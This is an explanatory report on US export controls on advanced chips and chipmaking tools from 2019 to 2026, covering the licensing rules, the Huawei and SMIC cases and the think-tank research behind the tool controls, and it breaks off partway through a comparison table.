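# US export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking tools, 2019 to 2026

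## How US export controls work and why chips can be controlled

Export controls require sellers to get a government's permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. The United States has long applied them to "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. Computer chips (semiconductors) are among the most important of these. Since 2018, the United States has tightened the rules to limit what China can buy of the most advanced chips and the machines that make them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, updated in December 2026, the government's stated aims are to keep the American lead in chips and artificial intelligence, slow China's development of rival capabilities, and hinder Chinese policies that turn commercial technology to military purposes.

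The US government began by tightening controls on individual companies, including the memory-chip maker Fujian Jinhua in 2018 and the telecoms firm Huawei in 2019. In October 2022 it imposed controls on whole classes of chips and tools for all of China, and it tightened those rules in 2023 and 2024. Since 2025 it has approved sales of some AI chips that it had earlier blocked, but in November 2026 it also put new controls on data centres abroad that let customers use American chips remotely. All of these measures rest on one statute and one set of regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers.

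### The law and the three kinds of control

Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act, which has no expiry date, in August 2018. Much of the Act made existing powers permanent. The previous statute, from 1979, repeatedly lapsed, and presidents kept the controls in force by declaring emergencies. According to Fergusson, Kerr and Casey (2021), in *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, the system ran on emergency powers for nearly 24 years, from 1994 to 2018, apart from one ten-month renewal.

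The Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* (2018), gives the president broad power to control exports but attaches conditions. The government is to use controls "only after full consideration of the impact on the economy" and only as far as necessary. Congress also wrote that controls work best when several countries apply them together, and that one country's controls alone are generally less effective if buyers can easily get the same goods elsewhere. Another clause forbids fees for licence applications. It drew little notice until 2025, when the Trump administration arranged to take a share of the revenue from certain chip sales to China.

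BIS implements the Act through the Export Administration Regulations, which let it control a sale based on the item, the buyer or the use.

Item-based controls use the Commerce Control List, a catalogue of goods, software and technical data. Each entry has a code, a technical description and a reason for control. Some entries depend on an item's performance. One of the tests for AI chips is a measure of computing power that BIS calls total processing performance. If an entry applies to China, sales to any buyer there, public or private, need a licence. An American company that shows controlled technical data to a Chinese engineer in California may also need a licence, because this counts as a "deemed export".

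The US controls exports by buyer mainly through the Entity List, which names foreign companies and bodies that the government considers involved, or likely to become involved, in activities against US security or foreign policy. A listing can require a licence even for goods that no catalogue entry restricts. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2008) widened the grounds for listing and set out a right to ask for removal. Because the list works by name, a listed company can avoid the restrictions by setting up an unlisted firm or buying through one. In September 2025 BIS tried to close this gap by extending the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed firms. The Wire China estimated that this would cover more than 20,000 additional companies. BIS then suspended the rule, currently until January 10, 2027, as part of a trade truce with Beijing.

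Control by use is the hardest of the three to enforce because it depends on knowing what the buyer does with the item. BIS can require a licence for an ordinary item if the seller knows, or has reason to know, that it will be used in a weapon, a Chinese supercomputer or the production of advanced chips. The Congressional Research Service notes that Chinese policy deliberately blurs the line between military and civilian bodies, and that BIS has had trouble inspecting licensed buyers in China.

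### One shipment through the tests

Suppose a company in Malaysia builds a $10 million machine for etching patterns into silicon and sells it to a chip factory in Shanghai. The machine never enters the United States. It contains $2 million of American parts that would need a licence if exported to China on their own, and $1.5 million that would not.

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, which sets out the scope of the export regulations, a foreign-made product comes under US control when the controlled American content in it exceeds a set share of its value. This share, called the de minimis threshold, is 10 percent for a few embargoed destinations such as Iran and 25 percent for other countries, including China. The bureau's *De minimis Rules Guidelines* leave out parts that need no licence for the destination. A $10 million machine with $2 million of controlled parts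 is therefore at 20 percent, which keeps it outside the rules at the 25 percent threshold. With $3 million of controlled parts, it would be at 30 percent and fall under them. For some goods the threshold is zero. Since December 2024, a single American chip has been enough to bring certain advanced chipmaking tools under US control when they are bound for China.

The foreign direct product rule separately covers a foreign-made item if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. The advanced tools are also covered if they contain a chip from such a plant. Because chip factories all over the world use American equipment, a controller chip from Taiwan can put a Malaysian machine under American law even if the machine has no American parts. BIS first aimed a version of the rule at a single company,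 Huawei, in 2020. BIS exempts tools from certain countries whose own controls match the American ones, but this example assumes that no exemption applies.

Being subject to the regulations does not by itself mean that a sale needs a licence. That depends on the item, the buyer and the use:

- If the machine is one of the advanced types that BIS controls for all of China, the seller needs a licence whoever the buyer is.
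- If it is a less advanced type, the buyer matters. The December 2024 rule singled out 16 Chinese entities, and for them a wider version of the direct product rule applies and covers many more kinds of tool.
- If the buyer is not one of the 16 but the seller knows that the factory makes advanced chips, that use brings in the same wider rule.
- If the tool is a less advanced type and the factory is an unlisted one that makes only old generations of chips, the Malaysian company can ship without asking Washington.

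When a sale needs a licence, BIS reviews the application under a set policy. Under a presumption of denial, it refuses unless there is a special reason to approve, while case-by-case review means weighing each sale on its merits. The difference is large in practice, though BIS stated in 2023 that a presumption of denial still leaves room for individual approvals. BIS can also change the controls by changing only the review policy. In January 2026 it made sales of Nvidia's H200, an AI chip, easier to approve by moving the chip from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, while still requiring a licence.

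Two other tools can change whether the Malaysian seller needs a licence. One is the validated end user programme, which BIS created in 2007. If the Shanghai factory had this status, the seller could send it approved types of equipment without a licence for each shipment. The Chinese plants of the South Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix had this status until the end of 2025. The other tool is the "is informed" letter. If BIS learned something worrying about the Shanghai factory, it could tell the Malaysian company directly that its sales there now need a licence. BIS can do this orally, as long as written notice follows within two working days. In May 2025 it reportedly sent such letters to three major suppliers of chip-design software. The letters take effect at once and need no published rule, so it is hard for outsiders to know what the controls are at a given moment.

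### Who decides, and what happens when they disagree

Applications go to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), and the departments of Defense, State and Energy can review any of them. BIS's *Part 750* gives the bureau nine days to take a first step, such as referring the application to the other departments. They then have 30 days to recommend approval or denial. A department that gives no reasoned recommendation in time counts as having no objection.

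Suppose Commerce wants to approve the Malaysian machine and Defense wants to refuse it. The case goes to the Operating Committee, a body of officials from the four departments. The committee discusses the case, but the chair decides, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Operating Committee (OC)* page, and the Commerce Department picks the chair. Defense then has five days to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, where officials at the assistant secretary level decide by majority vote. Further appeals can go to the Export Administration Review Board, on which the four secretaries vote, and finally to the president. A Senate-confirmed official has to request the first appeal, and the head of the department has to make the later ones. The case must be settled or reach the president within 90 days, not counting time spent on things like checks on the buyer. The president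 has no deadline.

Commerce can formally be outvoted at the two middle levels. But a department that objects to a sale has to act within days and use a senior official's time, and most single licences are probably not worth that. The Congressional Research Service concludes that the chair's role and the short deadlines let BIS shape outcomes. A bill in the previous Congress would have required the Operating Committee to decide by majority vote. The 2018 Act already allows such votes in a few areas, including "emerging or foundational technology", according to the U.S. Code. Applicants learn the decision but not what concerns the departments raised, according to a former chair of the Operating Committee in an article published by the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims.

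The Entity List has its own committee and a different voting rule. The same four departments sit on it, along with the Treasury where appropriate. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, they add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one or change its entry, so a single department can block a removal.

The White House takes a much bigger part in the large rules on chips than in decisions about particular licences and listings. The National Security Council, the president's staff for foreign and defence policy, brings the departments together and can push a rule that BIS would not have written alone. BIS was unusually open about this in November 2026, when it announced that the Treasury and the Council had written and directed the new rule on data centres. The president can also step in, as Donald Trump did in 2025 to overturn BIS's refusal of a licence for another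 Nvidia chip, the H20. Congress wrote the statute and can amend it, but on chip controls it has mostly used hearings, letters and demands for licensing data. Several bills would put existing BIS rules into law so that an administration could not drop them.

### Why chips can be controlled

US export controls would have little effect if China could buy the same goods elsewhere. *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China* (Khan, 2020), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, explains that it often cannot because the United States and a small number of democratic allies were the only producers of advanced chips and of many inputs needed to make them.

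Making a chip begins with design. Engineers lay out and check billions of transistors with specialised software, and two of its largest suppliers, Synopsys and Cadence, are American. Nvidia's work largely ends at this stage, because it owns no chip factory and sends its designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others. TSMC in Taiwan is the leading foundry for advanced chips, Samsung in South Korea also makes them, and SMIC is the leading foundry in China.

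The foundry builds the circuit in layers on a silicon disc called a wafer. A deposition tool lays down a thin film of material, a lithography machine shines light through a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive coating, an etching tool cuts the pattern into the film, and process control tools check for defects. The factory repeats this cycle many times. The industry calls each generation of the technology a "node" and labels it in nanometres. A smaller number means a more advanced chip, although the number no longer measures any real feature. The most advanced nodes rely on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells machines that use it. Later rules also had to deal with the older deep ultraviolet machines, because they can print finer patterns if the factory exposes the same layer several times, although this adds steps and causes more faults.

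An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. The main makers are SK Hynix, Samsung and the American company Micron. Packaging then joins the memory and processor into one unit. Good packaging can partly make up for an older node, since a designer can combine several weaker chips into a more powerful one.

Khan's October 2020 survey of the controls lets readers compare where American and allied firms were strong with what the United States then controlled for every buyer in China.

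| Product | Leading suppliers | US control for all of China, October 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-design software | Synopsys, Cadence (US) | None |
| Deposition tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research (US); Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Some types |
| Optical lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | EUV machines only |
| Etching tools | Lam Research, Applied Materials (US); Tokyo Electron (Japan) | None |
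| Process control tools | KLA (US) | None |
| Graphics processors, the main AI chips | Nvidia, AMD (US) | None |

In hindsight, the gaps in the last column are striking, especially the one in the last row. But one case had already shown how much power the suppliers in the middle columns could give Washington. In 2018 BIS put the Chinese memory maker Fujian Jinhua on the Entity List over the alleged theft of trade secrets from Micron. The company had just built a $6 billion plant and was still installing its tools. Khan recounts that staff from Applied Materials left on the day of the announcement and engineers from KLA, Lam Research and ASML soon followed. Fujian Jinhua halted operations in 2019.

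The listing did not clearly bind ASML, a Dutch company. Khan suggests that ASML may have complied because its machines were of little use in a factory without American deposition, etching and process control tools. Executives at Japanese toolmakers, speaking anonymously, instead cited fairness and fear of an American backlash if they took their competitors' customers. American leverage therefore came partly from law and partly from a factory's need for every kind of tool at once. This leverage had limits. Fujian Jinhua was a newcomer still setting up, but a factory that already has its machines can keep running for some time, and Japanese or Dutch firms could decide differently when the lost sales were larger.

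### Policy before 2018

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls through a committee called CoCom, and a sister committee handled controls on China from 1952. CoCom dissolved in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, is looser because, as Fergusson and colleagues point out, its members cannot block one another's sales. They agree on a common list of sensitive goods, but each government decides its own licences. Russia is a member. Taiwan's legal status keeps it out, but it bases its own control list on Wassenaar's.

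The US approach to China had been to keep selling it technology while staying ahead. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, described this old approach as a sliding scale, where the United States only needed to stay a couple of generations ahead. Under such a policy, a tool that is too advanced to sell to China one year becomes acceptable to sell once American and allied firms have something better.

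Khan found that BIS granted most licences for listed chip technology, and that the list covered less by 2018 than it had before. American exports of chipmaking tools to China more than doubled between 2014 and 2019, and Khan attributes much of the rise to the shrinking list. BIS did sometimes restrict exports over plainly military concerns. In 2015, for example, it put several of China's national supercomputing centres on the Entity List. Yet in 2016 the American chip designer AMD could still form a joint venture with Sugon, a Chinese maker of supercomputers, to design processors based on AMD's technology. Until 2020, BIS also waived the licence requirement for some sales to Chinese military firms if the goods were for non-military use.

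China's plans put the approach under strain. In 2014, its government set a goal of building a world-leading industry in every part of the chip supply chain by 2030. Sales to China earned money for American firms but also helped Chinese firms towards that goal. Whether the sales were worth making depended on whether China would have reached the goal without them, and nearly every later dispute about the controls involves that question.

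### How to tell whether research shaped a rule

Think tanks and government commissions published many proposals for chip controls from 2019 on, and several rules look much like them. This similarity does not prove that the proposals influenced the rules. Evidence that research informed a rule comes in three grades of strength.

The best evidence is a statement by an official, or in the rule itself, that the research played a part. Even such a statement should be read with some care, because officials also cite studies to defend decisions they have already made.

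Evidence that the researchers joined the government and worked on the rule is weaker but still substantial. In those jobs, they could bring their ideas directly into the rule. But they may have been carrying out a policy that others had chosen, or the government may have hired them because it already agreed with them.

The weakest evidence that a proposal influenced a rule is that it came first and resembles the rule. Resemblance proves particularly little in this field because only a few firms make the most important tools. Anyone inside or outside the government who studied the supply chain to find ways to slow China was likely to arrive at the same short list of machines.

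## Huawei and SMIC: controls on single companies, 2019–2020

### Why the government listed Huawei

On May 16, 2019, BIS put Huawei and 68 of its affiliates on the Entity List. Huawei was the world's largest producer of telecoms equipment and, through its subsidiary HiSilicon, a strong chip designer. In late 2018 only Huawei and Apple were selling phones with 7-nanometre processors, and TSMC made the chips for both.

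The stated grounds for listing Huawei were alleged violations of US sanctions on Iran and had little to do with chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) cited a federal indictment in New York that charged Huawei with 13 counts. Prosecutors alleged that Huawei had knowingly supplied goods, technology and banking services from the United States to Iran without the required Treasury licence, and had conspired to obstruct the officials who enforce the sanctions. BIS listed the affiliates, in 26 countries and territories, because it expected Huawei to use them to get around the restrictions. From then on, anyone selling these companies an item subject to US export regulations needed a licence, and BIS reviewed applications under a presumption of denial.

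Officials also had wider national security concerns about Huawei. Announcing the listing with President Trump's support, Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said it would keep foreign-owned companies from using American technology in ways that could undermine US national security or foreign policy (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2019). According to *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, the security concern at first was Huawei's role in building 5G mobile networks. The same concern led the Federal Communications Commission to bar carriers from spending federal subsidies on Huawei equipment in November 2019, and Congress to pass a law in February 2020 authorising $1 billion to help rural carriers replace it. Huawei's phones and processors became a target only later, when officials saw that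 the company was using its skill in chip design to get round the listing.

### Why the listing missed chips made in Taiwan

The listing did much less damage than officials had expected. Gregory Allen of CSIS told The Wire China that it was "a humbling experience for the Trump administration" because of the "massive gap" between the pain officials had promised and the pain they inflicted. Companies found that many of their goods did not count as US exports.

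Under the de minimis rule, US controls apply to a foreign-made product sold to China when controlled American content makes up more than 25 percent of its value. Suppose a foundry in Taiwan sells Huawei a phone processor for $60, and the chip contains $3 of American content that would need a licence for China. That is 5 percent of the price, and the chip would need more than $15 of such content before the rule applied. The foundry may have used American etching machines worth millions of dollars, and the designers may have used American software, but neither counts because neither is inside the chip.

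The existing foreign direct product rule was narrow. It covered foreign-made goods that were themselves controlled for national security reasons or fell into certain military and space categories, which generally excluded ordinary phone processors.

American companies could use the same gap. CSIS found that Intel, Qualcomm and Xilinx kept selling Huawei many types of advanced chips because they made them outside the United States. Meanwhile Huawei was using American software to design its own replacements for American chips and having foreign foundries make them. Industry sources told CSIS that American firms lost revenue because of this substitution, not because of the ban itself. So the listing gave Huawei a reason to drop American suppliers and left it able to do so. In May 2020 Ross complained that Huawei had stepped up its efforts to undermine the restrictions "through an indigenization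 effort", but added that this effort still depended on American technology, a dependence that the next rule exploited.

### How BIS rewrote the product rule, twice

The new version took effect on May 15, 2020, and applied only to Huawei and its listed affiliates. Under the May 2020 rule, a HiSilicon processor came under American control as follows:

1. HiSilicon's engineers lay out the chip with design software that is subject to US regulations. The design is a direct product of that software, so the design itself becomes subject to the regulations.
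2. HiSilicon sends the design to TSMC. TSMC's factory contains American equipment, or foreign equipment developed with specified American technology. BIS counted any equipment essential to production, including testing machines.
3. The finished chip comes from such a plant and follows a Huawei design. These two facts together make it subject to US regulations, whatever share of its value is American.
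4. If TSMC knows that the chip is going to Huawei, it needs a licence to ship it.

BIS let foundries deliver chips without a licence until September 14, 2020, if production had started before May 15.

The third step was the weak point because it required a Huawei design. Another company could design a standard processor, have it made on the same machines in the same factory, and sell it to Huawei freely. CSIS describes a "massive stockpiling effort" by Huawei in the months that followed.

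The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) received eleven comments on the rule, a few of which warned that Huawei could still obtain foreign chips made with American technology. On August 17, 2020, BIS's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) removed the design condition. Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Tightens Export Restrictions on Huawei* (2020) noted that the ban now applied whether or not an item was "specifically designed by or for Huawei". It covered any chip that was a product of the specified American technology or equipment if Huawei was involved in the deal. Huawei was involved if it was the buyer, the end user or another party to the sale, or if the chip would go into something that Huawei made, bought or ordered.

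The table shows how this affected ordinary chips bound for Huawei. All the foreign-made chips in it have less than 25 percent controlled American content.

| Chip sold to Huawei | From May 2019 | From May 2020 | From August 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipped from the United States | Licence | Licence | Licence |
| HiSilicon design, made in Taiwan with American equipment | No licence | Licence | Licence |
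| Another firm's standard design, made in the same plant | No licence | No licence | Licence |
| Designed and made abroad without the specified American technology | No licence | No licence | No licence |

The option in the last row was of little use to Huawei. CSIS reports that no factory makes 7-nanometre chips without controlled American technology, and that the Chinese chipmakers still willing to work with Huawei were generally far behind.

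For TSMC, the two rules together closed the business. Once the grace period ended in September 2020, it could not deliver HiSilicon's processors without a licence, and Huawei could not get round this by ordering another designer's chips from TSMC. The Wire China points out that TSMC's chips were neither made in the United States nor shipped through it. (Huawei later tried to reach TSMC through go-between firms.)

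In the comments, one industry association asked BIS to exempt older technology, such as radio and signal-conversion chips at 28 nanometres and above. BIS refused because it wanted to review every transaction. Another commenter argued that, if the aim was to stop Huawei designing its own chips, the United States should license ordinary American chips as substitutes, but BIS kept the presumption of denial for those chips. BIS did accept the complaint that the May rule was unfair because some firms needed licences to supply Huawei while competitors selling comparable foreign-made chips did not. American suppliers that were already shut out therefore had some reason to want a wider rule, even though the industry as a whole would have preferred looser rules.

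### What Huawei could still buy

Within a week of the listing, BIS had softened it with a temporary general licence, which companies could use without applying. BIS extended the licence repeatedly. According to International Trade Insights' *U.S. Adds 38 New Huawei Affiliates to Entity List* (2020), it allowed certain dealings needed to support networks, equipment and handsets that already existed when BIS listed Huawei. It did not allow companies to sell chips to Huawei for new phones.

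The main reason for the licence was that some American carriers relied on Huawei. The Rural Wireless Association told BIS that as many as a quarter of rural US carriers used Huawei equipment. When BIS asked in March 2020 whether to keep the licence, all 13 companies and trade associations that replied wanted to keep it. The other 12 replies came from individuals or anonymous writers, who wanted it ended immediately. BIS let the licence expire on August 13, 2020. It kept only the part that covers cybersecurity research and the disclosure of security flaws, because commenters had persuaded it that unpatched Huawei devices would put American users at risk.

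The August 2020 rule, which widened the ban, also included a more valuable opening. In a note, BIS said it would review applications case by case if they were for foreign-made items that could support telecoms equipment and devices only below the 5G level, such as 4G phones. Anything for 5G stayed under the presumption of denial.

BIS approved 113 licences worth $61 billion for Huawei's suppliers between November 2020 and April 2021, according to a Reuters analysis of Commerce documents cited by CSIS. Actual shipments may have been much smaller, because a licence permits a sale but does not prove that one happened. Still, the figure is hard to reconcile with a complete cutoff from suppliers. Washington was mainly cutting Huawei off from advanced chips, and from 5G phones in particular.

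The controls did Huawei serious harm. It sold 240 million phones in 2019, and early in 2023 it told investors that it hoped to sell 30 million that year. Its revenue fell by 28.5 percent between 2020 and 2021. To save its remaining chips for network equipment and its most expensive phones, Huawei sold most of its consumer smartphone business, which became a separate company called Honor. It also sold its business in servers with Intel processors, now called xFusion. The sale helped Honor too, because the Entity List applies to named companies and an independent Honor was not on it. Some of the fall in Huawei's revenue and phone sales reflects the loss of Honor, though Huawei would probably not have sold it without the controls.

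The damage to the phone business lasted about three years. In August 2023 Huawei returned to 5G phones with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC. CSIS also reports that US export controls in April 2018 on ZTE, another Chinese telecoms firm, and in 2019 on Huawei turned self-sufficiency in chips from an industrial goal for Beijing into a top national security priority. By 2021 the memory-chip maker YMTC, which neither action targeted, had more than 800 people working full-time to remove American suppliers, according to a Nikkei Asia report that CSIS cites.

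### SMIC and the 10-nanometre line

The new product rule restricted what SMIC, one of Huawei's manufacturers, could make for Huawei. The next step was to restrict what SMIC itself could buy by adding it to the Entity List. The Pentagon proposed this in early September 2020 to the committee of departments that decides on the list, according to a person familiar with the matter quoted in *Trump administration weighs blacklisting China's chipmaker SMIC*, a Reuters report in The Tribune. It was not clear at that point whether the other departments agreed. The American toolmakers Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA all stood to lose sales.

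SMIC denied any relationship with the Chinese military and said it was in "complete shock and perplexity". It also pointed out that BIS had trusted it enough to make it a validated end user in and before 2016. But an analyst told Fortune (2020) that Datang Telecom, a shareholder with a seat on SMIC's board, gave the company "a fairly strong link to the military".

On September 25, before the committee acted, BIS sent "is informed" letters to certain exporters, according to *Commerce Adds Seventy-Seven Parties to Export Blacklist*, a note by the law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed. The letters required licences for a set list of items going to SMIC, because of the risk of military use, and BIS applied a presumption of denial. In November, President Trump banned American investment in companies that the Pentagon labelled "Communist Chinese military companies". SMIC soon received that label, according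 to Thompson Hine's *BIS Adds 60 Companies to Its Entity List Including China's SMIC* (2020).

The listing took effect on December 18, 2020, and covered SMIC and ten related companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020) cited China's policy of "military-civil fusion" and evidence of dealings between SMIC and "entities of concern in the Chinese military industrial complex". Suppliers now needed a licence for everything subject to US regulations. Items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometres and below, including extreme ultraviolet technology, faced a presumption of denial, while BIS would review everything else case by case. Most entities in the same notice were treated more strictly. Of the 77 that BIS added that day, 60, including several universities and shipbuilding institutes, faced a presumption of denial for all items.

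The word "uniquely" weakened the rule. Suppose an American company wants to sell SMIC an etching tool for a 14-nanometre production line. SMIC could also use the tool to make 7-nanometre chips. Because the tool works for both, it is not uniquely required for the more advanced ones, so the application goes to case-by-case review. Such overlap is normal in the industry. According to CSIS's sources, a factory can sometimes reuse more than 90 percent of its equipment between these nodes. Suppliers pointed out the overlap in their applications, and licensing officers, who have to follow the text of the rule, frequently approved them. The Reuters analysis found 188 approved licences for SMIC's suppliers, worth nearly $42 billion, in the same six months from November 2020.

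The rule had a second gap, much like the one in Huawei's original listing. American toolmakers built some machines in places such as Singapore and Malaysia, and some of these were not subject to US regulations. BIS had written the new product rule for Huawei and did not extend it to SMIC, so suppliers could ship those machines to SMIC without applying for a license.

CSIS concludes that extreme ultraviolet lithography machines were almost the only thing the listing definitively blocked. American companies are not their main suppliers, and Washington was already working with the Dutch government to keep ASML's machines out of China. SMIC could instead use older deep ultraviolet machines to pursue 7-nanometre chips, as TSMC had done by 2018. Within weeks of the listing, the law firm Dorsey & Whitney warned in *US Govt Sanctions Chinese and Russian Entities* (2021) that SMIC might already have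 much of the technology that BIS was trying to deny it. SMIC was selling 7-nanometre chips by July 2022.

The wording was a mistake given BIS's stated aim of keeping SMIC from getting advanced production technology, though some officials may have wanted a limited measure that would protect toolmakers' sales of equipment for older chips. BIS did become stricter without changing the text. Industry sources told CSIS that from August 2021 it typically denied nearly all applications to supply SMIC's most advanced plants.

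### The military end-user list

On December 23, 2020, BIS published a separate list of "military end users" with 57 Chinese and 45 Russian names. A company on the list needs a licence only for specified items, and BIS reviews applications for those items with a presumption of denial. The company can still buy many other American goods freely.

In April 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expanded its controls on sales to military users in China, Russia and Venezuela, but left exporters to work out for themselves who counted as one. *Addition of 'Military End User' (MEU) List to the Export Administration Regulations* (2020) reports that the bureau received more than 80 requests for guidance, including questions about 34 particular companies and bodies. BIS then published a list of 102 military end users, all of which were already subject to the controls. The list made their names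 public to all exporters, whereas "is informed" letters and licence decisions are confidential to the companies that receive them. BIS warned that the list was incomplete, so sellers still had to check customers who were not on it.

### Did outside research shape these decisions?

In August 2020, SOS International, a defence contractor in Virginia, published a report on SMIC by its research arm, CIRA. The report said that SMIC had an ongoing relationship with CETC, a state-owned developer of military electronics. According to Whalen (2020), in the Washington Post article *US mulls cutting trade with China's biggest semiconductor manufacturer*, the report said that SMIC had helped CETC test new manufacturing technologies and had used CETC's technologies in its own production. It also said that Chinese military researchers had described in their papers how they used SMIC's technology to make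 chips.

The evidence that the report influenced the listing is of the weakest grade. The Pentagon proposed the listing only weeks after the report, and the grounds that BIS gave in December closely resemble the report's findings. But BIS named no outside report in its stated reasons, and a Pentagon spokeswoman declined to explain the review to Whalen. SOSi, as the contractor calls itself, later said that the report had "made international headlines", but this is evidence of publicity rather than influence. The Pentagon also had its own sources on Chinese military suppliers and could have reached the same view without the contractor. The report may still have helped officials make a public case that they could not make from classified material.

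The evidence of influence from companies is stronger. BIS wrote that it changed the Huawei product rule in August 2020 in response to public comments, and that it published the military end-user list partly because exporters had asked for names. These official statements are the best grade of evidence, but they concern practical advice about loopholes and compliance, not research on whether to restrict China. The outside document that BIS relied on for the original Huawei listing was a criminal indictment. BIS's stated reasons for these actions do not mention the National Security Council or the China hawks in Congress, so they do not show how hard either pushed.

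The rules also influenced researchers. Chris McGuire, who led research at a congressional commission on artificial intelligence, told The Wire China that the Trump administration had "demonstrated we had the regulatory tools to cut the Chinese off".

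## The research that proposed cutting China off from chipmaking tools, 2019–2021

In 2020, while the Trump administration was rewriting its rules for Huawei, researchers in Washington were working on a broader idea. The United States and its allies could stop selling China the machines every advanced chip factory needs, rather than restrict Chinese companies one at a time. Much of this work came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which opened at Georgetown University in January 2019. Several of its researchers joined the Biden White House in 2021 and worked on the controls of October 2022.

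Researchers first had to settle whether export controls suit AI at all. Buchanan (2019), a CSET fellow, told the Senate Banking Committee in July 2019 that both the legal tool and the technology have to be a good fit. Flynn (2020), in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, saw serious security risks if democracies lost their lead in AI, but called controls complicated tools that require a careful balance of interests. Chipmaking machines are a much better target for controls than AI software, which can be copied by anyone who obtains it. Khan (2021), in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, the most detailed of the CSET papers, looked for goods that are physical and hard to copy, expensive, dependent on know-how that is difficult to pass on, and available from only a few suppliers.

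### From computing power to chipmaking tools

CSET argued that progress in AI depends on computing power, which is affordable only with advanced chips. Making those chips requires machines that only a few allied countries produce and that China cannot replace soon. If the allies stopped selling the machines, China would have to keep importing its advanced chips, and the allies could decide which Chinese buyers got them.

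The research started from Buchanan (2020), *The AI triad and what it means for national security strategy*, which described modern AI as a product of computing power, algorithms and data. That summer, Buchanan argued in Foreign Affairs that American policy should focus less on data and more on computing power. In a late 2025 interview, ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, Buchanan traced this view to evidence that was very new at the time. A 2020 paper on "scaling laws" had measured how AI models improve as developers use more computing power, and GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released that May, seemed to confirm the pattern. Buchanan says the group that entered the White House in 2021 believed these hypotheses were sound but could not prove them. The emphasis on computing power was therefore a well-informed bet, and later AI progress has largely supported it.

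In principle, China could link up a larger number of old chips instead of using the newest ones. CSET argued that this would be expensive, since older chips use more power and do less work. Khan estimated that if China could make only chips older than the 16-nanometre generation, they would be five times as costly as the 5-nanometre chips then at the frontier. That is a large extra cost for a company, but a government that cared enough about the result might pay it.

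The figures on who makes chipmaking tools were the strongest part of the case for cutting China off from them. *Agile Alliances* (Imbrie, Fedasiuk and colleagues, February 2020) proposed ten projects for allied cooperation on AI, including one called "Exploit hardware chokepoints". Tarun Chhabra, later a central figure in the White House, was one of its five authors. The paper noted that China spent more than $260 billion a year on imported chips, about one and a half times what it spent on imported oil, and that American, Taiwanese and South Korean firms owned every factory that made leading AI chips at scale. It recommended that Washington work with the Netherlands and Japan on lithography machines, and with Japan on deposition, etching and process control tools.

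Two months later, Khan and Flynn (2020) reported in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands together held more than 90 percent of the market for chipmaking tools, while China held about 2 percent. The tools could account for as much as 80 percent of the cost of a new factory. Without tools from those three countries, China could construct factory buildings and train staff but would lack the machines to make advanced chips.

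Khan and Flynn thought China could not build its own chipmaking tools for the foreseeable future. They expected central planning to waste money, and they noted that China lacked experienced engineers, that the machines were extremely complex and that the leading firms had a long head start. Beijing had also not made tools a priority. By 2017 one of its main state chip funds had put $8.3 billion into factories and at most $1 billion into tools and materials. Khan noted that ASML sold its first extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine in 2010 and needed another decade to make the technology viable for mass production. Khan thought China would take at least ten years to sell an equivalent and might never manage it, though a surprise was possible.

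Chinese firms owned 15.2 percent of the world's chipmaking capacity, or 3 percent if advanced production is given more weight. Khan and Flynn estimated that controls could cut the weighted share to 0.2 percent. That figure assumes China has lost all its capacity at 45 nanometres and below because its imported machines have worn out and it cannot replace them. Whether and when that happens depends on how well China can repair the machines it has. Khan was more cautious in a 2021 paper, writing that advanced capacity would "freeze in place or even shrink". Chinese factories were already stockpiling, and Khan called the idea that China would fail to maintain its machines "more speculative".

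Khan cites a Cold War precedent in a note. In 1986 the Central Intelligence Agency estimated that the Soviet Union, then eight to nine years behind in chips, would have fallen another decade behind without Western technology. But it also estimated that the Soviets had spent $2 billion since the early 1970s to acquire more than 3,000 Western chipmaking machines, enough for 24 factories. Khan thinks the controls could have worked if governments had enforced them more strictly.

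### Which machines to block, and what to keep selling

Khan's simplest option was to control lithography alone. The Netherlands would keep blocking exports of EUV machines to China, and the Netherlands and Japan would also block immersion scanners, the most capable of the older deep ultraviolet machines. Lithography tools are fairly specific to a generation of chips, so governments can draw a clear line, and a factory that cannot get the right scanner has no reason to buy the other tools for the same production line. But the United States makes no such scanners, so it would be asking two allies to bear the cost. Khan also described a broader package that included American tools, which would show that Washington had "skin in the game" and would protect the policy if China invested heavily in lithography. If the Dutch refused to join, the United States and Japan could control other tools without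 them.

In every version, Khan proposed a presumption of denial for Chinese factories, because officials who reviewed applications case by case usually approved them, as they did for many of SMIC's suppliers. Khan suggested that governments could refuse licences to any company with a plant at 16 nanometres or below until it sold the plant. This rule would have covered SMIC, which had 14-nanometre lines. Alternatively, governments could insist on inspections.

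The harder choice was where to draw the line. Khan compared four cutoffs.

| Block tools for chips at or below | Cost of chips China could still make, relative to 5 nm | Expected Chinese spending on these tools, 2021 | Toolmakers' lost gross margin over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 nm | 25 times | $9.6 billion | $8.2 billion |
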